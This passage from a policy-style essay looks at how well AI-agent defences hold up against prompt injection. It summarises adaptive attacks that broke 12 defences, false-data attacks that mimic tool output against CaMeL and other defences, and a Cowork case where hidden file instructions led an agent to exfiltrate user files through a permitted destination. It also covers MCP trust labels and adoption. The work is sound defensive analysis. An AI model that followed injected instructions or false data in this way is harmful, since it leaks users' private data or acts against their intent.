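- **Gradients:** software uses the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text will help the attack.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model writes attacks, receives a score for each, and is updated to write better ones.
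- **Search:** a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attacks over many generations.
- **People:** more than 500 participants competed online to find attacks by hand.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, and none of the defences proved robust. In the human contest, participants succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks had succeeded in none.

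Two of the defences, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, change only the prompt. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time. The search method succeeded against both more than 95% of the time, and the contestants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One text that beat sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the user's task required. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against that, because the model treats the attacker's task as part of the request.

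The 12 defences also include StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which train a model on examples of injection, so the results count against hardening as well as against clever prompts. The rates are out of date, though, because the defences date from 2025 or before and the previous tables show that current models are much harder to fool. Nasr and colleagues also tested only whether a well-funded attacker could break each defence, not how much effort it took. Their 95% figure therefore doesn't predict the rate for Opus 5. But they also found that defences work less well against an attacker who has studied them than against old attacks, and that finding still holds.

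Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have joined this kind of testing. They worked with Gray Swan and with American and British government institutes on the large public competition in indirect prompt injection that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe.

A more recent experiment found a smaller gap. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of defences on an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash in AgentDojo. They used the benchmark's fixed attacks, then 100 attacks written for each combination. To see what the defences contributed, they also replayed the tailored attacks against the same agent without the defences.

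| Defences | Legitimate tasks completed | Fixed attacks | Tailored attacks | Tailored attacks, defences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked untrusted text, restricted tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% | 18% |
| Checked actions, cleaned tool results | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11% | 44% |
| Four defences together | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8% | 14% |

The four-defence combination stopped all the fixed attacks, partly because it blocked nearly everything the agent tried to do. The agent completed only 2 of 40 legitimate tasks with it, compared with 32 when undefended. The combination did no better against tailored attacks than the one that left the agent useful.

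Chen and colleagues then had a language model search for attacks, with at most five tries per task. It got past every combination, in one task out of eight or ten. The attacks it settled on often contained no commands and looked like ordinary data, such as new billing details or a calendar entry.

CaMeL let none of the fixed attacks succeed in the same tests, but it completed only 30% of the legitimate tasks and used nearly five times as many tokens as the undefended agent. In the attacked runs, it never made a call that changes anything, such as a payment or a message, even when the user wanted one, so it avoided the attacks at least partly by doing very little. The two-defence combination in the first row of the table seems better for an agent that can tolerate an occasional failure, but its 8% failure rate against a prepared attacker is far too high for an agent that can't.

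Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and a newer one would probably resist more of these attacks. Chen and colleagues found that, without any defences, fixed attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time against Qwen-Max but 0.8% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### False data in a fixed plan

Hardening seems to do little against attacks that look like ordinary data. Choi and colleagues tested a GPT-5.2 agent on 96 AgentDojo tasks, using 935 attacks with hidden instructions and 108 with false data. In the false-data attacks, the attacker's text imitates the layout of a tool's output, so the model may misread who sent a message or which record a value belongs to.

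On the undefended agent, hidden instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time, or about twice in 935 attempts. False data succeeded 49.1% of the time. Choi and colleagues then added one defence at a time:

| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Filter that scans input for injections | 50.0% |
| None | 49.1% |
| Second model that reviews the agent's actions | 45.4% |
| Plan first, then execute | 40.7% |
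| Unpredictable field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 23.1% |
| Progent's tool permissions | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0.0% |

A hardened model has nothing to refuse in a false-data attack because it is still doing what the user asked. The filter caught 326 of the hidden instructions but none of the 108 false-data attacks. The reviewing model flagged 14 of those 108 and identified the real problem in one.

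A person asked to approve commands may do no better. The coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked ask for approval before they run a command, but the explanation they show the user is based on the same misreading, so a malicious command appears to come from a trusted colleague.

A fixed plan has the same weakness. Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to apply the fix that another maintainer recommended under issue 42. The plan is to fetch the comments, have the quarantined model find the maintainer's comment and extract the fix, and then apply it. If the model misidentifies a stranger's comment as the maintainer's, the agent applies the stranger's fix even though it followed the plan exactly.

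CaMeL without policies is essentially the dual LLM pattern, and it halved the attack success rate. Choi and colleagues attribute this to CaMeL keeping untrusted data in variables. Some of the reduction may also come from unfinished tasks, because a false value does no harm if the agent never uses it.

The 23.1% with normal policies is harder to interpret because of a fault in CaMeL's code, which Choi and colleagues found and reported to CaMeL's designers. The code dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, so untrusted values passed the policies as if they were trusted. The result therefore reflects the fault more than the policies.

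Strict mode stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its tasks when not under attack, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Testing the normal setting with the fault repaired would show how much of that loss is necessary.

Finer labels could reduce the drawbacks of this protection. A comment's author writes its text, but GitHub supplies the author's name and role. If the framework labels these fields separately and keeps them apart, ordinary code can select the comments written by maintainers. Text that imitates an author field wouldn't affect the selection, because the code reads the real field directly. The quarantined model would then receive only the text of the selected comments. FIDES can already label fields separately, but Choi and colleagues didn't test field-level labeling.

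This works best where the data has clear fields. On a web page, tracking which text came from the site and which came from its visitors closely enough to stop these attacks often makes the agent less useful. And if a stranger signs a false bug report with their real name, the label is correct even though the report is false, so a policy can only block the report's influence or ask someone to check it.

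The unpredictable field names in the table are a less demanding measure. The framework adds a random code to each name, so an attacker can't produce a convincing copy in advance. The agent still completed 83.3% of its tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false entry to a list, such as a payment the agent then included in a total. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser uses random codes for the buttons and links on a page, and it withstood an attack that fooled three other browsing agents. A framework could add random codes to the ordinary agent loop without isolating the planner.

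### What a sandbox has to allow

A sandbox doesn't evaluate data either. An agent needs access to some files, tools and addresses to be useful. The issue-sorting agent needs to contact GitHub, where anyone can publish text, so a rule that lets the agent contact only GitHub won't stop it from publishing a private file there.

Anthropic learned of such a case in Cowork. The sandbox worked as designed, but hidden instructions led the agent to send a user's files out through a destination that the sandbox had to permit. Anthropic had thought of its approved addresses as places the agent could contact. It now suggests treating each entry as permission to do anything possible at that address, and it has narrowed what Cowork can do at the destination used in this case.

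A misbehaving agent can still damage files in a folder the user shared with it. Restricting its access to files and tools limits that damage. Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, or allow changes but no deletions. Similarly, a read-only database account is safer than one that can write.

Harm done through permitted actions is also hard to notice. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. If the attacker's text ends up in the agent's memory or a shared folder, the agent may load it again in every later session.

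Isolation could have helped in the Cowork case, because the instructions were in a file. A planner that never read the file would have had no reason to send anything. But people share folders with an agent so that it can work from their contents, and if the user had asked it to send something, only a data policy could have checked the destination. That policy would have had to record who could read files at the approved destination, a detail missing from Anthropic's own list.

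Developers also have a reason to keep the sandbox whatever else they add. Anthropic found that the older, widely used parts of its containment had been dependable, and that the part that failed was a proxy it had written itself. CaMeL's lost labels are the same kind of fault. The guarantee of a fixed plan holds only if the code that provides it is correct, and that code is much newer than the operating-system features that sandboxes depend on.

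### Where isolation adds most

The value of isolation varies a good deal with the threat:

| Threat | Hardened model in a sandbox | Added by a fixed plan | Added by data policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text tells the agent to use a permitted tool for something extra | Usually fails | Rules it out | A second barrier |
| False data changes a value the task needs | Often succeeds | Some protection | Can block it if the labels are right |
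| Hidden text puts private data into a message the user requested | Usually fails | Almost nothing | Can block it if someone has recorded who may read the data |
| The user pastes in a harmful prompt | The sandbox limits the damage | Nothing | Depends on the policy |
| A stranger exaggerates a fault | May succeed | Nothing | Can only flag the source |

A fixed plan gives the strongest protection in the first row, where it reduces a small chance of failure to zero. The value of that reduction depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In the example of 1,000 repositories, one attack is expected to succeed. If the footer can only add a comment that takes an hour to clean up, isolation saves about $60 of labor across all the repositories. If each agent can send out customer records and a leak costs $500,000, isolation saves an expected $500,000. Even if the model were a hundred times harder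 to fool, the expected loss without isolation would be $5,000.

Agents of the second kind need dangerous permissions to do their jobs, such as paying invoices or answering customers from a company's records, so a sandbox can't take those permissions away. They also often run with nobody there to interrupt them. Many of these jobs have predictable steps, which makes them some of the easier ones to isolate.

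A fixed plan without policies adds much less protection against false data and leaks through a requested message. Choi and colleagues' 25% would be unacceptable in an agent that makes payments. A developer who adopts only the dual LLM pattern is protected mainly against hidden instructions, which the best models already resist well. Most of the protection that hardening doesn't provide comes from the labels and policies, which also take most of the work to implement.

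That comparison assumes one of the best models. The maker of a finished product can choose such a model, but the developers of a general framework can't assume their users will. Chen and colleagues' undefended agent was about 15 times as easy to attack with Qwen-Max as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A fixed plan gives the same guarantee with either model, so the case for it is stronger in a general framework than in a finished product.

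## What would make frameworks adopt isolation

Hardened models and sandboxes are weakest against false data, which takes labels and policies to stop. Framework makers can't label data from tools they have never seen, but the makers of those tools can, and each would have to do it only once for all its users. Framework makers could change how their frameworks handle unlabelled tools. Product teams could give agents narrower jobs, and customers, insurers and courts could make leaks more expensive for the companies responsible. Cheaper models and better planners would also help, but they will probably arrive regardless of interest in isolation.

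### Labels that arrive with the data

GitHub has begun to label the results from its own MCP server, which connects agents to GitHub. The client, meaning the program that runs the agent, has to request the labels with a header, X-MCP-Features: ifc_labels. The server then attaches a label to each result it covers. For an issue in a public repository, it looks roughly like this:

```json
"_meta": {
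  "com.github.ifc/labels": {
    "$": { "integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": "public" }
  }
}
```

The dollar sign means the label covers the whole result. The format Microsoft describes also allows a separate label for a single field.

The label goes in "_meta", MCP's field for extra information. Clients that don't recognise the entry ignore it, so existing agents keep working, but their developers get no warning that the labels aren't protecting them.

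The 18 May version of GitHub's labelling code, documented in pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), had four functions, for files, issues, searches and the user's profile. A later version has 17. Some of its rules depend on details that few outside developers would think of. A list of a public project's releases is public unless it includes a draft, which only people with write access can see. Logs from automated tests are untrusted because they can repeat text from a stranger's proposed change. Security alerts are private even when the repository is public.

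GitHub's code is also stricter than Microsoft's description of it. According to the code's documentation, issue text is untrusted even in private repositories, so a customer's email pasted into a private issue would be correctly labeled as untrusted.

GitHub puts one label on the whole result, even for a list of issues from several repositories. An agent can copy everything in its context to the same place, so if each item had its own label, a "public" label on one could help private text from another leak. But a single label treats an issue's text and its author's name as equally untrusted. The defence against forged author fields needs a separate label for each field, because it relies on software reading the real author field directly.

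### A standard for labels

Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal to add labels and policies to the protocol, but gives no date. Until the protocol includes them, the labels are useful mainly to clients whose developers know about them. In a post on tool hints, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project recommends the "_meta" field for trying out ideas, and notes that off-the-shelf clients won't read entries they don't recognize.

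Engineers at GitHub and OpenAI have written a related proposal, called Trust and Sensitivity Annotations, after finding gaps while running the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in production. It was a draft in March 2026 and remained one in April, when MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group to discuss it. The group, which includes two GitHub engineers who contributed to Microsoft's labelling work, can make recommendations but can't change the protocol. On 28 November, the MCP project's index of accepted and final proposals included none on trust or data labels.

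The proposal is unlikely to move quickly. In August the Model Context Protocol maintainers chose five priorities, including messaging between agents and servers, agent identity and better developer kits. Trust labels are not among them. Proposals outside these areas wait longer for review and need a stronger justification, according to the protocol's roadmap of 16 November. An older proposal also needs a sponsor before its next formal review.

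The next version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is due on 30 March 2027, and the maintainers must finish every proposal in it by mid-January. Proposals that miss the deadline move to a later release, and the first release after March is scheduled for September 2027. MCP could therefore have standard labels before September only if a proposal that was still waiting in late November gets through in about seven weeks.

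The group also has to decide whether labels belong on tools or on their results. MCP's existing hints describe a tool in advance, for example as one that only reads data. Such a hint isn't enough for a tool that reads files, because the same tool can return a public README or a private contract. GitHub's labels avoid this problem because the server works them out for each result.

A standard wouldn't guarantee that anyone used it. MCP already lets servers mark content with its intended audience and priority, but most implementers haven't adopted these marks, and the maintainers are considering removing them. Trust labels could fail the same way, because server and client makers each gain little from supporting them unless the other side does too. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it can work on both sides at once, as it has with GitHub's server and the Copilot command-line agent.

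Clients would also have to decide which servers' labels to trust. A malicious server could label an attacker's text as trusted, just as it can now describe a file-deleting tool as read-only. The MCP project tells clients not to rely on hints from untrusted servers, but most clients trust any server the user has installed.

### Treating unlabelled tools as untrusted

Before any standard exists, a framework can treat the output of every unlabelled tool as untrusted. Microsoft asked developers in May whether FIDES should do this, and its June documentation describes this rule.

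Suppose a framework did this by default and, once the agent had read untrusted text, also blocked any tool that changes something. The developer of an issue-sorting agent hasn't labelled anything and has added a tool, list_categories, that fetches the categories the maintainers have defined.

| Unlabelled tool | What it returns | What the strict default would break |
|---|---|---|
| read_issue | A stranger's report | Nothing that a correct label wouldn't also block |
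| read_file | The project's code and documentation | Fixing a typo in a file the agent has just read |
| list_categories | Names chosen by the maintainers | Choosing a category, if the framework hides untrusted text from the planner |
| post_comment | A confirmation | Editing a file after posting a comment, unless the framework exempts confirmations |

The developer could fix the last two rows quickly by labelling those results as trusted, because outsiders can't write them. The file is harder to label. GitHub's MCP server labels files in public repositories as untrusted, because anyone can propose a change that a maintainer then accepts. GitHub Agentic Workflows give files in the main version of the code the highest trust, because a maintainer has accepted them. Both rules are reasonable, but only the second would let the agent fix the typo. The right default depends on how carefully a project's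 maintainers review changes.

A fully cautious default would also treat unlabelled results as private. After its first unlabelled tool call, the agent would then need approval for every public comment. If it commented on 20 issues, the maintainer would get 20 prompts, all for harmless comments unless one of the issues contained an attack. Even Microsoft's stricter rule treats unlabelled results as untrusted but public.

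Turning on the strict rules overnight would break many working agents, and their developers might switch everything off. A framework's maker could introduce them in stages:

1. The framework lists unlabelled tools and records which calls the strict rules would have blocked, but blocks nothing.
2. The maker labels the tools it supplies, such as those for files, web pages and email, and uses MCP hints for the rest.
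3. New agents get the strict rules if they combine a tool that reads outside text with one that can send, pay or overwrite. Existing agents get a warning.
4. In a later major version, every agent gets the strict rules unless its developer turns them off in the code, where a colleague reviewing the code can see it.

FIDES already supports most of the first stage, because it can run without enforcing its policies. GitHub's workflows begin with the strict setting instead. GitHub Next suggests that maintainers start with the *approved* level, check the log of removed content, and lower the level if the agent needs to see more. Each run's summary counts the removed items by tool and by user, so a maintainer can tell whether the filter mostly blocks one spammer or dozens of honest reporters.

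A smarter planner could avoid some of the remaining refusals. Microsoft suggests telling the planner about the labels and policies so that it can work around them. For example, an informed planner that had to sort 20 issues and fix a typo could fix the typo first.

A cautious default also only helps if clients follow it. MCP has had one since March 2025. Clients are supposed to assume that a tool without hints can change or destroy data and that it interacts with external systems. Many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the assumption.

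### Agents built for one job

A product team can avoid many of these problems by building an agent for a single job. The steps are then easier to plan, and the team knows where the data comes from.

GitHub Agentic Workflows are the best-documented case. An owner writes a separate file for each job, which sets out the agent's instructions, the repositories it may use and the lowest trust level of the content it may read. GitHub Next recommends *merged* for agents that review or restructure code, *approved* for those that update documentation, and *unapproved* for those that sort issues. A general assistant that did all three jobs under one setting would either be unable to see the bug reports it had to sort or see strangers' text while it edited code.

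The system works because GitHub already stores the authorship and approval records it needs. A component called a guard turns these records into tags, and a second component compares the tags without having to interpret them.

Each item has a set of secrecy tags *S*, which record the private sources it came from, and a set of integrity tags *I*, which record how far it can be trusted. The agent has both sets too. In the full design, the agent may read an item only if

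*S*(item) ⊆ *S*(agent) and *I*(agent) ⊆ *I*(item).

Both conditions are reversed for writing. An agent cleared to read a private repository carries that repository's secrecy tag. A public issue lacks that tag, so the agent may not write to it. So far, GitHub enforces only the integrity rule for reading.

Including data from Jira, a program for tracking work, would require a new guard written for it, but the comparison would stay the same. GitHub plans to add other sources. Until it does, the design's success is better evidence about agents that work within one well-organised service than about assistants that combine email, files and the web.

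The planner here still reads whatever passes the filter, so it isn't fully isolated. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the gateway treats the attacker's comments as approved. Chrome's agent doesn't isolate its planner either. There appears to be no public account of a company running CaMeL or a complete dual LLM design in a finished product.

Framework makers could make this approach available to ordinary developers with templates for common jobs. A template for sorting GitHub issues could include a quarantined model that returns only a category, a planner that never reads the issue, and labels for GitHub's tools. The developer would fill in the project's name and categories. Because the template would be the quickest way to start, even developers who had never heard of prompt injection could get isolation by using it.

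### Guidance, contracts and liability

Public bodies and industry groups already warn developers about injection. Microsoft notes that OWASP, a software security nonprofit, puts it first on a list of risks. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists failure to separate input from instructions as its own category of threat. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned against expecting a fix like the one for SQL injection. These warnings give developers a reason to act, but developers can respond with a filter or a sandbox as easily as with isolation.

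A large customer could ask for stronger protection. The *Official Technical Assessment* from Defra, Britain's environment department, considers whether government should adopt GitHub's MCP server. It says the server's security depends entirely on the strength of its credentials, and warns that users may habitually grant it too much access. Narrow credentials contain an attack by limiting which repositories an injected instruction can affect, but they don't keep the instruction from reaching the planner.

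No procurement rule, insurance policy or court decision appears to require planner isolation. Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, is mostly voluntary, so it would affect framework makers mainly through customers who wrote it into their contracts.

Liability could make isolation worthwhile for the company that runs the agent. In the earlier example, isolation cost $2,400 and didn't pay for itself within a year, because customers bore most of the loss. If the company had to compensate them in full, isolation would save it $5,000 a year and pay for itself within six months.

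A company that has to pay for leaks will look for the cheapest way to prevent them. If a sandbox that costs $500 to set up removed most of the risk, the company would choose that first and add isolation only if the remaining risk justified the cost. A contract would favour isolation more clearly if it specified a guarantee, for example that no text from outside the company can cause a payment without a person's approval. A filter that works 99% of the time wouldn't meet that condition.

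### Attacks on public web pages

Customers will ask for guarantees sooner if attacks are common. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for known injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the passage quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The category would roughly triple in a year at that rate, but two dates don't establish a trend, and the percentage alone doesn't show how many pages were added.

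Most of the injections were crude. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying they mostly came from individual website authors who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. Google's researchers found little sign of the advanced methods described in recent papers. SecurityWeek drew the same conclusion in its headline, *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*.

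The security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated coordinated campaign in its own study. But it found the same injection templates on several websites, and took this as a sign that some attackers share organised tools.

These studies can't measure the whole threat. Google looked for known attacks, so it would tend to miss new wording and would probably miss false data that contains no instructions. A web archive also contains no private emails or company documents. But not every hidden instruction is an attack. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that site owners and contributors, as well as adversaries, can embed instructions in web pages.

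Evidence from the web currently gives framework makers little reason to adopt isolation. Hardened models already resist crude instructions well, and reports of pranks give a company no obvious reason to spend a week labelling its data.

### What a costly incident would change

A large theft would get more attention than any survey, but it might not lead to isolation. GitHub's response to a 2025 demonstration gives some idea of what would happen. The security company Invariant Labs showed that an issue in a public repository could make an agent using GitHub's MCP server publish data from private repositories.

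GitHub (2025) announced in August that the server would block calls that exposed recognisable secrets, such as passwords, in public repositories. In December, GitHub (2025) added software that removes hidden text and unsafe formatting before content reaches the model. Both are on by default. GitHub also added a lockdown mode, which limits the content an agent receives from a public repository to that written by people with write access. The first labels appeared in 2026, and clients still have to request them.

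These dates don't prove that the demonstration caused any of the changes. Filters came first and became the defaults. GitHub could add them to its own server without requiring anyone else to change their agents, whereas labels have no effect until a client checks them.

The filters would miss much of what labels can stop. A password scanner isn't designed to recognise the personal information in Invariant's test repositories, and removing hidden text would leave the visible footer in Microsoft's example. A policy based on labels could block both leaks because it depends on where the data came from.

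Large companies are also buying tools that watch agents from outside. In October 2026 Microsoft announced features to help organisations contain the risk from agents, which Abdo (2026) compares to a company's own staff in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, reports that the features assess each agent's risk and can stop it from making changes, require a person to step in, or shut it down. A security team can use these controls without redesigning how an agent plans, which makes them easier to buy after an incident.

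The response to an expensive attack would probably depend on who suffered the loss. According to the MCP project, developers of autonomous agents regard approval prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want richer hints about what tools do. The developers would probably tighten their sandboxes, and the companies might demand labels.

The best case for isolation would be an incident in which the filter, the model's training and the sandbox all worked as designed and data still left through a permitted channel. Even that might not persuade frameworks to adopt it. Anthropic responded to such a leak in Cowork by narrowing what the agent could do at the approved destination, which was sensible and much quicker than labelling every file.

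### Signs of real adoption

Changes that affect developers who never read the security documentation are better evidence of adoption than announcements are. A company can release isolation as an experiment and leave it experimental for years.

| Sign | Position in late 2026 | What would count as adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | FIDES works only if the developer attaches it | New agents that read outside text hide it from the planner unless the developer opts out |
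| Stable status | Experimental in mid-November | A supported release that companies can use in production |
| Coverage | Labels for many GitHub results, and for selected email and chat tools through a gateway | Labels for most common email, file, chat and browser tools |
| A shared standard | No accepted MCP proposal on trust labels | A final proposal, and clients from several companies that enforce it |
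| Independent tests | No published result for FIDES on AgentDyn | Outside researchers test the default settings on open-ended tasks |

Whether isolation is on by default matters most. About 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, according to the MCP project. That mode is much simpler than isolation, since it only prevents changes and needs no labels or policies. If isolation stays optional, the share of users who turn it on could easily be smaller.

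The examples developers copy matter nearly as much, and Microsoft's own FIDES examples differ on whether to hide untrusted text. A beginner tutorial that included isolation without drawing attention to it would be stronger evidence of change than a separate security article.

Stable status is easy to check. In July Microsoft announced that another feature of its Python framework, which gives agents reusable instructions, was stable and that developers could rely on it in production. A similar notice for FIDES would mean Microsoft was ready to support it for customers. For MCP, the equivalent is a proposal marked "Final". Changes to the core protocol now need conformance tests to reach that status, so client developers would have a common way to check that their clients handle labels correctly.

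Coverage is easier to exaggerate, because a server can send labels that no client checks. GitHub's labelling code, for instance, only describes the data and leaves enforcement to other software. Someone counting labelled tools should also count the clients that refuse a call because of a label.

The most useful test would use a framework's default settings, with labels and policies written by someone other than the defence's designers. The testers would give the agent open-ended tasks, such as a purchase that needs an emailed code, and let attackers adapt to the defence. They would report how many attacks succeeded, how many tasks the agent completed and how often it had to ask a person for approval.
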